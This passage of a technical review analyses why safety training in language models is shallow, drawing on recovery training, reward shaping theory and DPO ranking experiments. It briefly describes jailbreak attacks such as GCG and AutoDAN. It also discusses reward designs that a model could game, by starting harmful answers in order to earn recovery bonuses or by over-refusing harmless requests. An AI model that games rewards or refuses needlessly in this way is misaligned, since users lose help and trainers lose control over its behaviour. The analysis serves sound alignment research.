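If $p_0 = 0.01$ and $\mu = 5$, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by $e^5 \approx 148$ gives 148 to 99, a recovery probability of about 0.60. With $\gamma = 1$, the recovery probability is the same at every position. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the addition to the log-odds at token 50 is $5 \times 0.98^{49} \approx 1.86$, which multiplies the odds by about 6.4 and gives a recovery probability of about 0.06. At token 100, the probability is about 0.02.

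These are probabilities of recovering at the next token, so the chance of having recovered grows with each token. If $p_0$ stays at 0.01, a model trained with $\gamma = 1$ would almost certainly begin to recover within ten tokens of token 50. The chance is about 42 per cent for a model trained with $\gamma = 0.98$ and about 10 per cent for the starting model.

This discount weakens training for late recovery when $\gamma$ is below 1, but it doesn't reward the model for recovering sooner. The harmful prefixes come from $Q$, so each position is trained separately, and recovering at token 10 doesn't spare the model the penalty at token 50. Young also derives how far into a response recovery stays above a chosen level. With the numbers above, recovery falls below one half at the sixth token. Doubling $\mu$ to 10 keeps it above one half up to token 39.

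The argument for discounting is that it limits the KL divergence from the starting model. Raising the probability of recovery from 0.01 to 0.60 at a single position takes a KL divergence of about 2.1 nats, and with $\gamma = 1$ the model incurs a similar divergence at position after position. The required divergence also grows as recovery becomes less likely under the starting model. If $p_0$ is one in a million, the log-odds must rise by 13.8 just to make recovery an even chance. At token 50 with $\gamma = 0.98$, this requires a $\mu$ of about 37.

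The KL term in the objective averages over text that the model writes itself, but the formula weights each harmful prefix by how often $Q$ supplies it. Young notes in an appendix that, under the objective as written, the addition to the log-odds must be multiplied by the prefix's frequency in $Q$ divided by its frequency in the model's own output. For a prefix ten times as common in $Q$, the addition at token 50 becomes 18.6 instead of 1.86, and recovery is practically certain despite the discount. This is the ideal solution for a model that can set its behavior separately after every prefix, which real networks can't do. Young did not test either version of the formula on a real network.

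The penalty also counts only the first word of a recovery. Young's examples of recovery tokens include "I", which can begin "I can't help with that" or "I would start by". A model could write "Sorry" and carry on with the harmful answer, so developers would have to score what follows the recovery token too. Young also concedes that refusing halfway is sometimes worse than finishing the response and adding context.

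### Confident continuation

Lyu and colleagues explain weak late training without referring to how the scorer works. Their explanation concerns one factor in the product above, $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the model is evenly split and about 0.01 when one option has a probability of 0.99. Training therefore has very little effect when the model already strongly favors one option.

They call the underlying property *autoregressive consistency*. In its strict form, for any small $\epsilon$ there is a position after which the starting model gives each next token of the training response a probability above $1-\epsilon$. They prove that the gradient of the model's predictions beyond that position is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ bounds how strongly the network's outputs depend on its weights. They extend this to many training steps by arguing that if one update barely changes the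 late predictions, they stay confident, so the next update also has little effect on them.

Intuitively, once a refusal has begun with "I'm sorry, but I", the starting model can finish it unaided, so it has little to learn from the remaining words. The proof covers DPO and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, but not reinforcement learning on the model's own responses.

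The weak point is the size of $\epsilon$. With the measured average probability of about 0.5, the bound becomes $C\sqrt{1}$, which is no reduction. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their data support only a softened version of the assumption. An average of 0.5 could come from a mixture of many near-certain tokens and a few open choices, in which case the model would learn little from most late tokens. The averages can't show whether it does.

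The explanation does imply that training can change the model's behaviour at late positions when the training text there contains a word the model gives low probability. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01 after a harmful passage, training it to imitate that word produces a strong gradient. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on refusals interrupted by a 50-token harmful passage, after which the refusal starts again. When they tested the model with 25-token harmful passages at random points, it continued without any refusal phrase 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.6 per cent for a copy trained on ordinary refusals. Searching for refusal phrases is a crude measure, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

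### Whether position itself weakens training

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute the problem to token position itself. They give two reasons for this *gradient concentration*. First, later tokens depend on a longer context, which they argue dilutes the gradient as it passes through the network. Second, early tokens influence every later prediction, so the computation behind them receives gradients from many terms of the training loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term. In the product above, this would make the log-odds less sensitive to the weights at later positions.

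Bach and colleagues define a quantity that would test this, the size of the gradient of $\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ at each position, but report no measurements of it. Their evidence is indirect. The divergence between a safety-trained Llama model and a base model fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 over the first 20 tokens, which is expected under every explanation here. They also counted "base-favored" tokens, which the base model rates as more likely than the safety-trained model does, and treated them as a sign of unfinished training. After harmful prefixes, the count fell from about 45 at the first few positions to 35 after the fifteenth. If base-favored tokens mark unfinished training and late positions are the undertrained ones, the count should have risen, so they have to attribute the high early count to a separate cause. The models they compared for this count also came from different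 releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so safety training was not the only difference between them.

Penalizing base-favored tokens during generation reduced harmful output after a four-token harmful prefix from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent. This doesn't establish why the late positions had been left unchanged, because pushing a model away from its base version at every position might help whatever the cause.

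A more basic objection is that pretraining uses the same token-by-token loss and teaches models to predict late tokens very well. If positions far from the start of the response received too little gradient, pretraining should have the same problem. The recovery training by Lyu and colleagues also supports this objection, since it succeeded at points throughout the response.

### The Markov-chain account

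Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, ask a different question, namely how likely a model is ever to reach harmful text. A language model with a limited context window is equivalent to a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one, if each state is a possible text. The probability of ever reaching a harmful state is

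$$p_0^\top (I - Q)^{-1} Q_{\mathrm{harm}} \mathbf{1}$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution over starting states, $I$ is the identity matrix, $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving among states that are not yet harmful but could become so, and $Q_{\mathrm{harm}}$ holds the probabilities of moving from those states into harmful ones. (These symbols are unrelated to Young's.) Suppose a model that has written "Sure" stays noncommittal with probability 0.7 at each step, refuses with probability 0.2 and writes something harmful with probability 0.1. It eventually becomes harmful with probability 0.1 / (1 − 0.7), or one third. If training doubles the chance of refusing at each step to 0.4, leaving 0.5 for staying noncommittal, this probability falls to one fifth.

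The calculation assumes that refusal is absorbing, meaning that a model that has refused never goes back. The main theorem of Kao and colleagues describes how training could make refusal absorbing. Each training step adds a little to the probability of staying in a refusal, and after enough steps the chance of leaving falls below any chosen level. Their $\gamma$ shrinks these additions from one training step to the next and does not apply to token positions. In their worked example, a refusal state starts with a 0.7 chance of persisting and becomes almost permanent after 65 steps. However, summing the additions as the proof prescribes gives a "probability" of about 1.5, so they rescale the numbers in their simulations. The theorem is better read as a description of what steady pressure towards refusal would do than as a prediction for an actual training run.

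Kao and colleagues also assume the pressure that Young tries to locate. They add a bias towards refusal to the model by hand instead of deriving it from a reward. Their theorem does not cover the move from harmful text back to a refusal. Because the formula counts only whether the model ever reaches a harmful state, it works like a first-harm scorer and gives no credit for recovering afterwards.

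The experiments used three models with at most about two billion parameters, and a one-billion-parameter model as the judge. Moving the refusal to varying positions in the training examples raised the average safety score of Google's Gemma 2B from 0.42 to between 0.46 and 0.61, depending on the method. The later conference version, *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, reports improvements across six models. The result supports training with refusals at varied positions, but the experiments did not vary a reward.

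### What would separate the explanations

All of these explanations fit the finding that safety training changes a model most at its first few tokens, so we can't use it to choose between them. They could also all be partly right, because the factors multiply.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) offers some evidence that position alone does not determine where safety training changes a model. Its model writes an assessment of the conversation before a token that records its decision. The divergence between the versions with and without safety training peaked near the decision token and faded afterwards, even though that token came later in the output. But a decision token both determines how harmful the response will be and is hard to predict in advance, so the result fits both Young's explanation and that of Lyu and colleagues.

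Researchers could separate these two explanations by changing the scorer. They would train two copies of a model from the same harmful prefixes, one with a first-harm reward and the other with a cumulative reward. Young's theorem implies that only the cumulative reward directly trains recovery, while confident continuation gives no reason to expect a difference. To test for an effect of position, researchers could compare gradients at early and late tokens that are equally predictable to the model.

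High divergence from the starting model at late positions is not enough to show deep alignment. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models with automatically checkable rewards, reports high divergence throughout its responses to safety prompts and interprets this as deep alignment. In the simplest version of the theory, each position has its own parameters, and late divergence should be close to zero. But Young notes that a real network uses the same weights at every position, so training the first few tokens also shifts the later ones. Young predicts that this spillover changes the late text without making recovery more likely than in the starting model.

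That prediction goes further than the proof. Young shows that late changes are uncorrelated with harm, but this is true by definition beyond the horizon, where the harm score can no longer vary. A model that learned to say "I cannot" at every position would satisfy the same equation. Spillover could therefore teach recovery by accident, and may partly explain why Llama3-Instruct changed course in 96 per cent of attempts on C2-Eval. But its developer may just as well have trained it on recoveries, and C2-Eval did not include the untuned base model for comparison.

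Young also assumes that harm is a known function of the tokens, and both parts of that assumption are doubtful. Harm depends on meaning, and the first sentence of a response can commit it to a harmful plan that the rest could carry out in many different wordings, so a horizon counted in tokens may not match the point at which the harm is settled. In practice, the score also comes from a reward model, which may give little weight to the later part of a response and so have its own horizon. The experiments with shortened responses don't rule this out. A developer can check for it before training by continuing some harmful prefixes with a recovery and others with more harm, then comparing the scores.

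## When extra reward changes the stopping point and when it does not

Young's recovery penalty scores the model at every position instead of scoring only the finished response. The total extra reward by the end of the response determines whether reward given partway through can make an earlier stop better.

### The shaping theorem

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of addition *reward shaping*, and it can teach an agent the wrong behavior. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, collecting the reward each time it rode towards the goal.

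Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that the slides present, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer picks any function $\Phi$, called a *potential*, that gives each state a number. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an additional

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With no discounting, the agent gains when it reaches a state of higher potential and loses the same amount when it goes back, so riding in a circle earns nothing. The theorem is that the policies that are optimal with this extra reward are exactly those that are optimal without it. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of addition may change the best policy, unless the designer can assume something more about the task.

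For text, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. A response passes through states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_N$, where $s_0$ is the prompt alone and $s_N$ is the finished response. The extra reward over the whole response is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign when the model reaches that prefix and a minus sign when it leaves, so these terms cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the prompt. If the final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ is zero, shaping therefore adds the same constant, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to the reward for every response to that prompt, which can't change how the responses rank. The constant can't change the outcome of training with a KL penalty either, since the penalty does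 not depend on the reward.

### Why the final potential must be zero

The proof fails if finished responses have different potentials. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) notes that Ng and colleagues ruled out extra reward for actions taken in a goal state but did not set a fixed potential for the goal state, which still affects the reward for the step that reaches it.

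In Grześ's example, an episode can end in two places. One has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. After shaping, the good ending is worth $100 + 10\gamma$ and the worthless one $1{,}000\gamma$, so the agent prefers the worthless one whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1. Setting the extra reward for the last step to zero doesn't help, because the sum of extra rewards then stops one term earlier and still includes the potential of the state before the end. Instead, the potential of the final state has to be zero.

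In a task with one goal and no discounting, the leftover term is the same every time, so it doesn't change which policy is best. With language models the term can vary, because almost every response ends in a different state and at a different length. Grześ points out that any state where training cuts an episode short counts as an ending, so the final potential must also be zero when a response is cut off at a length limit, such as 1,000 tokens. If a response continues past those same 1,000 tokens, the potential at that point can keep its ordinary value.

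### Stopping after two harmful tokens or after six

Suppose a model starts answering a harmful request. In one response it switches to a refusal after two harmful tokens, and in another after six. The grader scores both responses 0.5 because it checks only that a response contains some harm and ends in a refusal.

A developer now adds shaping, setting $\Phi$ to the negative of the prefix's predicted harm. A classifier predicts a harm of 0.2 for the prompt alone, and each harmful token raises the prediction by 0.1. For simplicity, the refusal and the end of the response count as one final step, and $\gamma$ is 1.

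| | Stop after token 2 | Stop after token 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shaping on the harmful tokens | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Shaping on the final step, zero final potential | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| **Total, zero final potential** | **0.7** | **0.7** |
| Shaping on the final step, potential left as it was | 0 | 0 |
| **Total, potential left as it was** | **0.3** | **−0.1** |

When the final potential is zero, the last step raises the potential from −0.4 or −0.8 to 0. The longer response loses more reward on its harmful tokens but gets more back at the end, so both responses finish above the grader's score by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0) = 0.2$.

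If the developer forgets the reset, the finished response keeps the potential of its last harmful prefix, and the final step adds no extra reward. Stopping early then scores 0.4 higher, which is the difference in predicted harm between the two prefixes. The developer may well want that preference, but it comes from an ordinary penalty on predicted harm. The theorem guarantees that even a useless classifier leaves the best response unchanged only when the reset is in place, so without it a bad classifier can make a bad response optimal.

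In text, the guarantee depends entirely on this final reset. A prefix records everything the model has written, so the model can never return to an earlier state or reach the same state by two routes. Any token-level reward can therefore be written as $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is the extra reward collected so far. For example, a penalty of 0.05 for each harmful token fits the formula if $\Phi$ is −0.05 times the number of harmful tokens, but it still favors stopping early. To tell whether a reward leaves the best response unchanged, a developer has to check whether $\Phi$ is reset at the last step.

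Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, claims that an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but the proof has a gap. The method trains a small network to separate preferred from rejected responses and adds its output to the reward as a sum of potential differences. The proof relies only on the fact that this sum depends on the initial and terminal states alone. But the terminal state is the response itself, so the sum can still favour some responses over others, and the paper never sets the terminal potential to zero to prevent this. When Chu added the term to GRPO, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, rose from 84.3 to 90.8 per cent. With the terminal potential set to zero, the term would have cancelled under GRPO, so the gain suggests that the network acted as a second reward model and changed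 the training objective.

In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) correctly distinguish extra reward that changes the best response length from extra reward that does not. They trained a model to predict how much of a response remains and suggest using the prediction as a potential, set to zero at the end of the response. Tokens that bring the end closer would then receive more reward immediately, but short responses would not score better overall. To make short responses score better, a developer would have to penalize each token without cancelling the penalty later.

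Correct shaping can help a model learn when to stop producing harmful output, but if the grader gives early and late stops the same score, shaping won't create an incentive to stop earlier.

### What shaping does to the updates

Shaping can still change how a model learns, though for some algorithms it does nothing. From any prefix $s$, the shaping reward still to come adds up to $-\Phi(s)$ when $\gamma$ is 1, whatever the model writes next. With discounting, the same holds for the discounted sum. Let $V(s)$ be the average final outcome from that prefix and $Q(s,a)$ the average outcome if the next token is $a$. As Klassen notes, shaping lowers both by $\Phi(s)$ for every policy, so the advantage stays the same:

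$$A'(s,a) = \left[Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)\right] - \left[V(s) - \Phi(s)\right] = A(s,a)$$

An algorithm using exact advantages would make the same updates with or without shaping, so shaping can't supply the gradient that is missing beyond the harm horizon. A classifier may still give different tokens different scores there, but the final step cancels those differences.

When GRPO uses one total score per response, adding the same amount to every score leaves the estimated advantages unchanged, even if those estimates aren't exact. For example, if shaping adds 0.2 to the score of every answer to the password request, the mean also rises by 0.2 and the standard deviation stays the same.

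The step-graded variant of GRPO behaves differently because it normalizes the grades before adding them up, so it subtracts the group's mean more often from a response with more steps. In a group made up of the two responses above, one has three steps and the other has seven. Without shaping, the first token's advantage is +1.0 in the shorter response and −1.0 in the longer one, although the grader scored them equally. With shaping, the advantages are +0.57 and −0.57. Normalization already favored the early stop without shaping, and shaping reduced the size of that effect. The theorem covers only the rewards themselves, so its guarantee doesn't extend to what an implementation does to them afterwards.

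In PPO, shaping can help early in training, but only until the value model becomes accurate. If the value model still predicts 0 for every prefix, every harmful token in the example gets an advantage of 0. Shaping adds −0.1 directly to each of these advantages, so the language model learns which tokens were harmful before the value model has learned anything.

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several reinforcement learning algorithms, a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. The ideal potential is therefore the true value of each state under the best policy, since the learner then has nothing left to estimate. For a reward based on harm, the negative of the expected harm from the current prefix is a reasonable approximation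 of that value. Each token's shaping reward is then $-\Delta_t$, which in Young's analysis is the amount by which the token lowered the expected harm.

In *RED*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) reward each token by the change it causes in a reward model's score. They found smaller gains with an algorithm that has no value model than with PPO, and the dependence on value estimates may also explain this difference.

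A poor potential can slow learning. Some algorithms have no value model and credit each token only with the reward that follows it. With these algorithms, shaping adds $-\Phi(s)$ to each token's credit, which leaves the average update unchanged but can make individual updates noisier. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained four models with an algorithm of this kind, using token rewards recovered from a model that had learned to imitate good answers. Leaving in a noisy potential term lowered win rates on three instruction-following tests by 2 to 9 percentage points, even though in theory such a term can't change the best policy.

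### Potentials that change during training

A harm classifier may become less accurate as the model's writing changes, so developers might want to retrain it during training. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) updated their potential during training on simulated robot tasks, relying on an earlier proof that a changing potential does not alter which policy is best. Zhang and colleagues recommend freezing their length potential because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. Zhang and colleagues did not test a frozen or a changing potential in reinforcement learning.

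The two positions can be reconciled. The telescoping proof holds only if each intermediate potential has the same value when the model arrives at a prefix and when it leaves. If the classifier rates a prefix at −0.4 on arrival and an update changes this to −0.5 before the next token, the two values no longer cancel, and the response's total reward includes an unearned 0.1. Developers can easily avoid this in language model training by waiting until the responses are complete and scoring a whole batch with one version of the classifier. The extra reward then adds the same constant to every response to a given prompt in that batch.

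That preserves the ranking of responses, but the value model learned its predictions under the old potential, so after each update they are wrong by the amount the potential changed. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem by recalculating the stored rewards whenever they retrain the potential. They also keep the potential below 0.9 when the reward for reaching the goal is 1, so that the final step always has a positive reward. The theorem doesn't require this limit, but without it a learner with imperfect estimates might avoid a final step that appears to have a negative reward.

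### Rewards that do favor an earlier stop

When the grader is indifferent between the two responses, extra reward can make the earlier stop better only if it leaves them with different totals. Here are three ways to do this, applied to the same example.

| Extra reward | Stop after token 2 | Stop after token 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shaping with zero final potential | 0.70 | 0.70 |
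| Cost of 0.05 per harmful token | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Discount, $\gamma$ = 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Bonus of 0.3 for recovery within four tokens | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The most direct way to change the stopping point is to penalize each harmful token. The penalty must exceed what the model gains by continuing. If four more harmful tokens raised the grader's score by 0.3, a total penalty of 0.2 for those tokens would not change the choice. The penalty also lowers the probability of harm above which refusing outright earns more reward than answering.

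Discounting favors the early stop here only because the score is positive. If the grader gave both responses −0.5 for containing harm, the discounted scores would be −0.48 for the early stop and −0.44 for the later one, so the model would score higher by writing more harmful text. A discount also applies to harmless requests, where it penalizes answers for being long. Li and colleagues, in *Beyond Imitation*, tried discount factors from 0.93 to 1 on ordinary instructions, and all four of their models did best with no discount. They weren't studying harm, but the result suggests that using a discount to get earlier stops would make models worse at following ordinary instructions.

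The bonus can also make a recovery score higher than an immediate refusal. If an immediate refusal scores 1.0, a bonus of 0.3 keeps an early recovery below that, but a bonus of 0.6 would raise it to 1.1. The model would then score highest by deliberately starting a harmful answer and retracting it. If the developer gives the bonus every time the model switches from harm to refusal, the model can collect it repeatedly by alternating between the two, much as the bicycle agent rode in circles.

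Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, also warn that even a one-time bonus can change which course of action is best, and that a bonus at every step can favor delaying the end of an episode. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write extra rewards for simple grid games. In one game, where the agent must get past lava, Claude's first attempt cut the agent's success rate from 64 to 38 per cent, although results varied widely between training runs.

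### How the sign of the reward affects when an agent stops

A reward unrelated to timing can still favor late stops if it is positive at every step, or early stops if it is negative at every step. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, produces an estimate $D$, between 0 and 1, of how much each action looks like the expert's. One common reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, and another, $\log D$, is never positive. After an episode ends, the agent implicitly receives zero reward forever.

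With the positive reward, ending the episode means giving up further reward, so the agent delays. Kostrikov and colleagues give the example of a task that takes two moves. An agent that goes back and repeats its first move before finishing collects about 37 per cent more reward than the expert, by their figures. With the negative reward, every further step lowers the agent's total, so it ends the episode as soon as it can. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias, respectively.

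The effect can be strong enough to look like learning. Kostrikov and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, with a discriminator that returned 0.5 for everything. Hopper therefore received a fixed reward for staying up and no information about the expert, but still reached about a third of the expert's score. On tasks where a robot arm had to finish quickly, the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

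The same problem occurs in language models. Token log-probabilities are never positive, so a reward that adds them up favors short responses. Li and colleagues therefore subtracted the log-probabilities of an earlier version of the model from their token rewards. When they removed that correction, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against its starting model on AlpacaEval fell from 60.6 to 49.8 per cent, and the other three models' win rates fell by similar amounts. They attribute the drop to the bias towards short responses. That is plausible, but a lower win rate doesn't prove that the responses became shorter.

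A harm classifier used as a token reward could change where the model stops on harmless requests. Suppose it gives harmless tokens an average of −0.002 instead of 0. A 300-token answer then loses 0.6, while a ten-token refusal loses 0.02. The model earns more by refusing unless the final grader scores the answer more than 0.58 higher than the refusal, even when nothing about the request looks dangerous. If harmless tokens earn an average of +0.002 instead, the model can earn more by adding paragraphs of safety advice to every refusal.

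Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning a reward for the state after the episode, based on whether the expert would have ended there, instead of treating the end as worth zero. With this reward, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. According to the 2020 paper, this method can hinder learning when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. A language model's response can end in a refusal, a finished harmful answer, a finished helpful answer or a cut-off at the length limit, so a single value for ending would not be enough.

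Using the classifier as a potential would remove both errors, because the final step cancels the extra reward from earlier steps, but it would also remove the preference for stopping early. Developers who want that preference without penalizing harmless answers for each token can rank early recoveries above late ones when judging complete responses.

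## Experiments that rank earlier recovery above later recovery

Xu and colleagues appear to have been the first to train models on data that ranks earlier recovery above later recovery. They used their dataset, C2-Syn, to train two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama2-Chat and Qwen2. Both recovered more often after training, Llama2-Chat by a wide margin, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the ranking.

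### Building the ranked responses

The harmful text came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of requests with responses from Llama-family models. Xu and colleagues kept requests that contained "How" or "What" and had an unsafe response of more than 80 tokens. They drew 50,000 for training and took the 500 C2-Eval test cases from the rest, so the trained models had not seen the test requests but had trained on similar harmful text.

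They cut each harmful response at four punctuation marks. At each cut they added one of 16 phrases, such as "However, I cannot provide", and had Llama2-Chat write the rest of the recovery. They varied the phrase so that the models would not learn to rely on a single one. Three of the researchers checked 200 recoveries and judged 98 per cent of them effective. In one failure, Llama2-Chat followed "But I must emphasize that" with only advice to see a doctor for the best results.

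Llama2-Chat also wrote the fully safe response, which ranks above the four recoveries and the full harmful answer. The dataset has 15 pairs per request, or 750,000 pairs in total. Both models were trained on it with DPO for three passes, with $\beta$ set to 1.

### Results after training

The table gives recovery rates on C2-Eval and success rates for four jailbreak attacks. GCG adds an optimized string of characters to the request, PAIR has another language model rewrite it, AutoDAN evolves long role-play prompts, and CipherChat writes the request in a cipher.

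| Measure (%) | Llama2-Chat | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery after 10 harmful tokens | 66.6 → 90.9 | 85.4 → 89.4 |
| Mean recovery, 10 to 80 tokens | 61.6 → 83.5 | 85.5 → 86.9 |
| GCG success | 71.0 → 38.6 | 66.7 → 46.0 |
| PAIR success | 10 → 8 | 26 → 25 |
| AutoDAN success | 54 → 52 | 98 → 97 |
| CipherChat success | 75 → 50 | 50 → 25 |

Qwen2 started much higher and had less room to improve. The effect on jailbreaks was uneven, with a large drop for GCG and almost none for PAIR or AutoDAN. All four CipherChat rates are multiples of 25, so that test may have used very few prompts.

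Xu and colleagues' examples suggest that the drops come from the model refusing at the start, rather than from better recovery, which is their explanation. They print one response to each of the four attacks, and in all four the trained model refuses from its first sentence, so it has nothing to recover from. Five of the 15 pairs train the model to do this by ranking the wholly safe response above each of the others.

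Scores on general benchmarks mostly moved by less than a point. Xu and colleagues describe the decline as under 1 per cent, which slightly understates it. Llama2-Chat fell from 23.0 to 21.8 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, Qwen2 fell from 8.41 to 7.95, while Llama2-Chat rose from 6.27 to 6.93.

### What the fifteen pairs teach

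The results do not show what each kind of pair contributed, but the DPO loss allows some predictions. Xu and colleagues do not report the count that follows, which comes from an analysis of the dataset's design.

Because a shared opening cancels in the DPO loss, the implied rewards of two responses with the same first $m$ tokens differ by

$$s(y_w) - s(y_l) = \beta \sum_{t>m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} - \beta \sum_{t>m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}$$

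*TAB-PO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO for structured output such as JSON, notes that the update comes only from the first difference between the two responses onwards.

In C2-Syn, five pairs compare the wholly safe response with another response and usually diverge within the first few words. Four pairs diverge at the first cut, three at the second, two at the third and one at the fourth. In each of these ten pairs, the preferred response recovers at the cut while the rejected one continues the harmful answer. The training signal at the point of divergence is therefore always in the right direction, but the first cut receives four times as much of it as the last.

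The problem is that DPO lowers the probability of everything in the rejected response after the two responses diverge, including the words that begin a late recovery. The response that recovers at the fourth cut is preferred in one pair, against the full harmful answer, and rejected in four, so training pushes the probability of the "However" that begins its recovery up once and down four times.

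Training also pushes down the harmful words that would otherwise follow the fourth cut, and the net effect depends on both. Suppose that at each cut the model either recovers, with probability $p$, or continues. Let $R$ be the number of pairs that the recovery at that cut wins minus the number it loses. Let $H$ be the number of pairs in which one response continues past the cut and the other does not, since the one that continues always loses. On the first update, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so all pairs have equal weight, and the push on the log-odds of recovery is proportional to

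$$R(1-p) + Hp$$

| Cut | Pairs won | Pairs lost | $R$ | $H$ | Push at $p$ = 0.03 | Push at $p$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 | +3 | 8 | +3.15 | +5.5 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | +1 | 9 | +1.24 | +5.0 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | −1 | 8 | −0.73 | +3.5 |
| Fourth | 1 | 4 | −3 | 5 | −2.76 | +1.0 |

At the fourth cut, training pushes the model toward recovery only if it already recovers there more than three eighths of the time. Before training, Llama2-Chat recovered in about 60 per cent of its 32-token continuations. If the chance of recovery were the same at every token, it would be about 3 per cent per token, though it is probably higher at punctuation marks. So the first updates may well make late recovery less likely.

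The ranking does not require this. A model could satisfy all 15 pairs by recovering more often at every cut. Late-recovery responses would then be rare because the model would seldom get that far without recovering.

Training may also correct the problem over time. A pair's weight shrinks once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin. With $\beta$ at 1, a gap of 3 in log-likelihood, measured relative to the frozen copy, cuts the weight from 0.5 to below 0.05. The four pairs in which the late recovery ranks lower would therefore soon have little influence, while the one in which it should rank higher would gain weight if early updates had led the model to rank that pair incorrectly. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a more usual setting, the gap would have to be ten times as large for the same reduction, so the penalty on late recovery could last longer.

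A real network also uses the same weights at every cut. If it treated the four cuts as one situation, the pushes at $p$ = 0.03 would add up to +0.9, and recovery would become more likely at all of them.

Xu and colleagues report the trained models' recovery rates after 10 harmful tokens and the mean over all eight prefix lengths. The mean for 20 to 80 tokens can be calculated from these figures, which allows a rough comparison of gains after short and longer prefixes. For Llama2-Chat, the 20-to-80-token mean rose from 60.9 to 82.4 per cent, a gain of 21.5 points, compared with 24.3 points after 10 tokens. For Qwen2, it rose from 85.5 to 86.5 per cent, a gain of 1.1 points, compared with 4.0 after 10 tokens.

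Both models gained a little less on the longer prefixes, as the count predicts, but Llama2-Chat clearly did not get worse at recovering from them overall. Xu and colleagues also added up the probabilities that Llama2-Chat gave to words such as "sorry" and "however" right after a harmful prefix. Contrary to the prediction, training raised this total most noticeably for prefixes of more than 30 tokens, though the measurement used only 20 prompts.

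Neither result tests the count closely. Eighty tokens may be nearly all of a short harmful response or the first third of a long one, and Qwen2's average could mask a drop at the longest prefixes. The simplest interpretation is that the models mainly learned a general habit of recovering. In one example, the trained Qwen2 stops and says "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", which is not among the 16 phrases in its training data.

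### When two recoveries are too similar

The count treats each choice separately, but an update that changes one response's probability also changes that of similar responses. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this *gradient entanglement*. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. A DPO update moves the model's parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so for a small step

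$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\left(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size, $\beta$ and the pair's weight. The gap between the two responses always widens, but the preferred response becomes more likely only if $g_w \cdot g_l$ is smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$. If $\|g_w\|^2$ is 4, $\|g_l\|^2$ is 9 and $g_w \cdot g_l$ is 5, the preferred response changes by $-C$ and the rejected one by $-4C$. Both become less likely, and the loss still falls.

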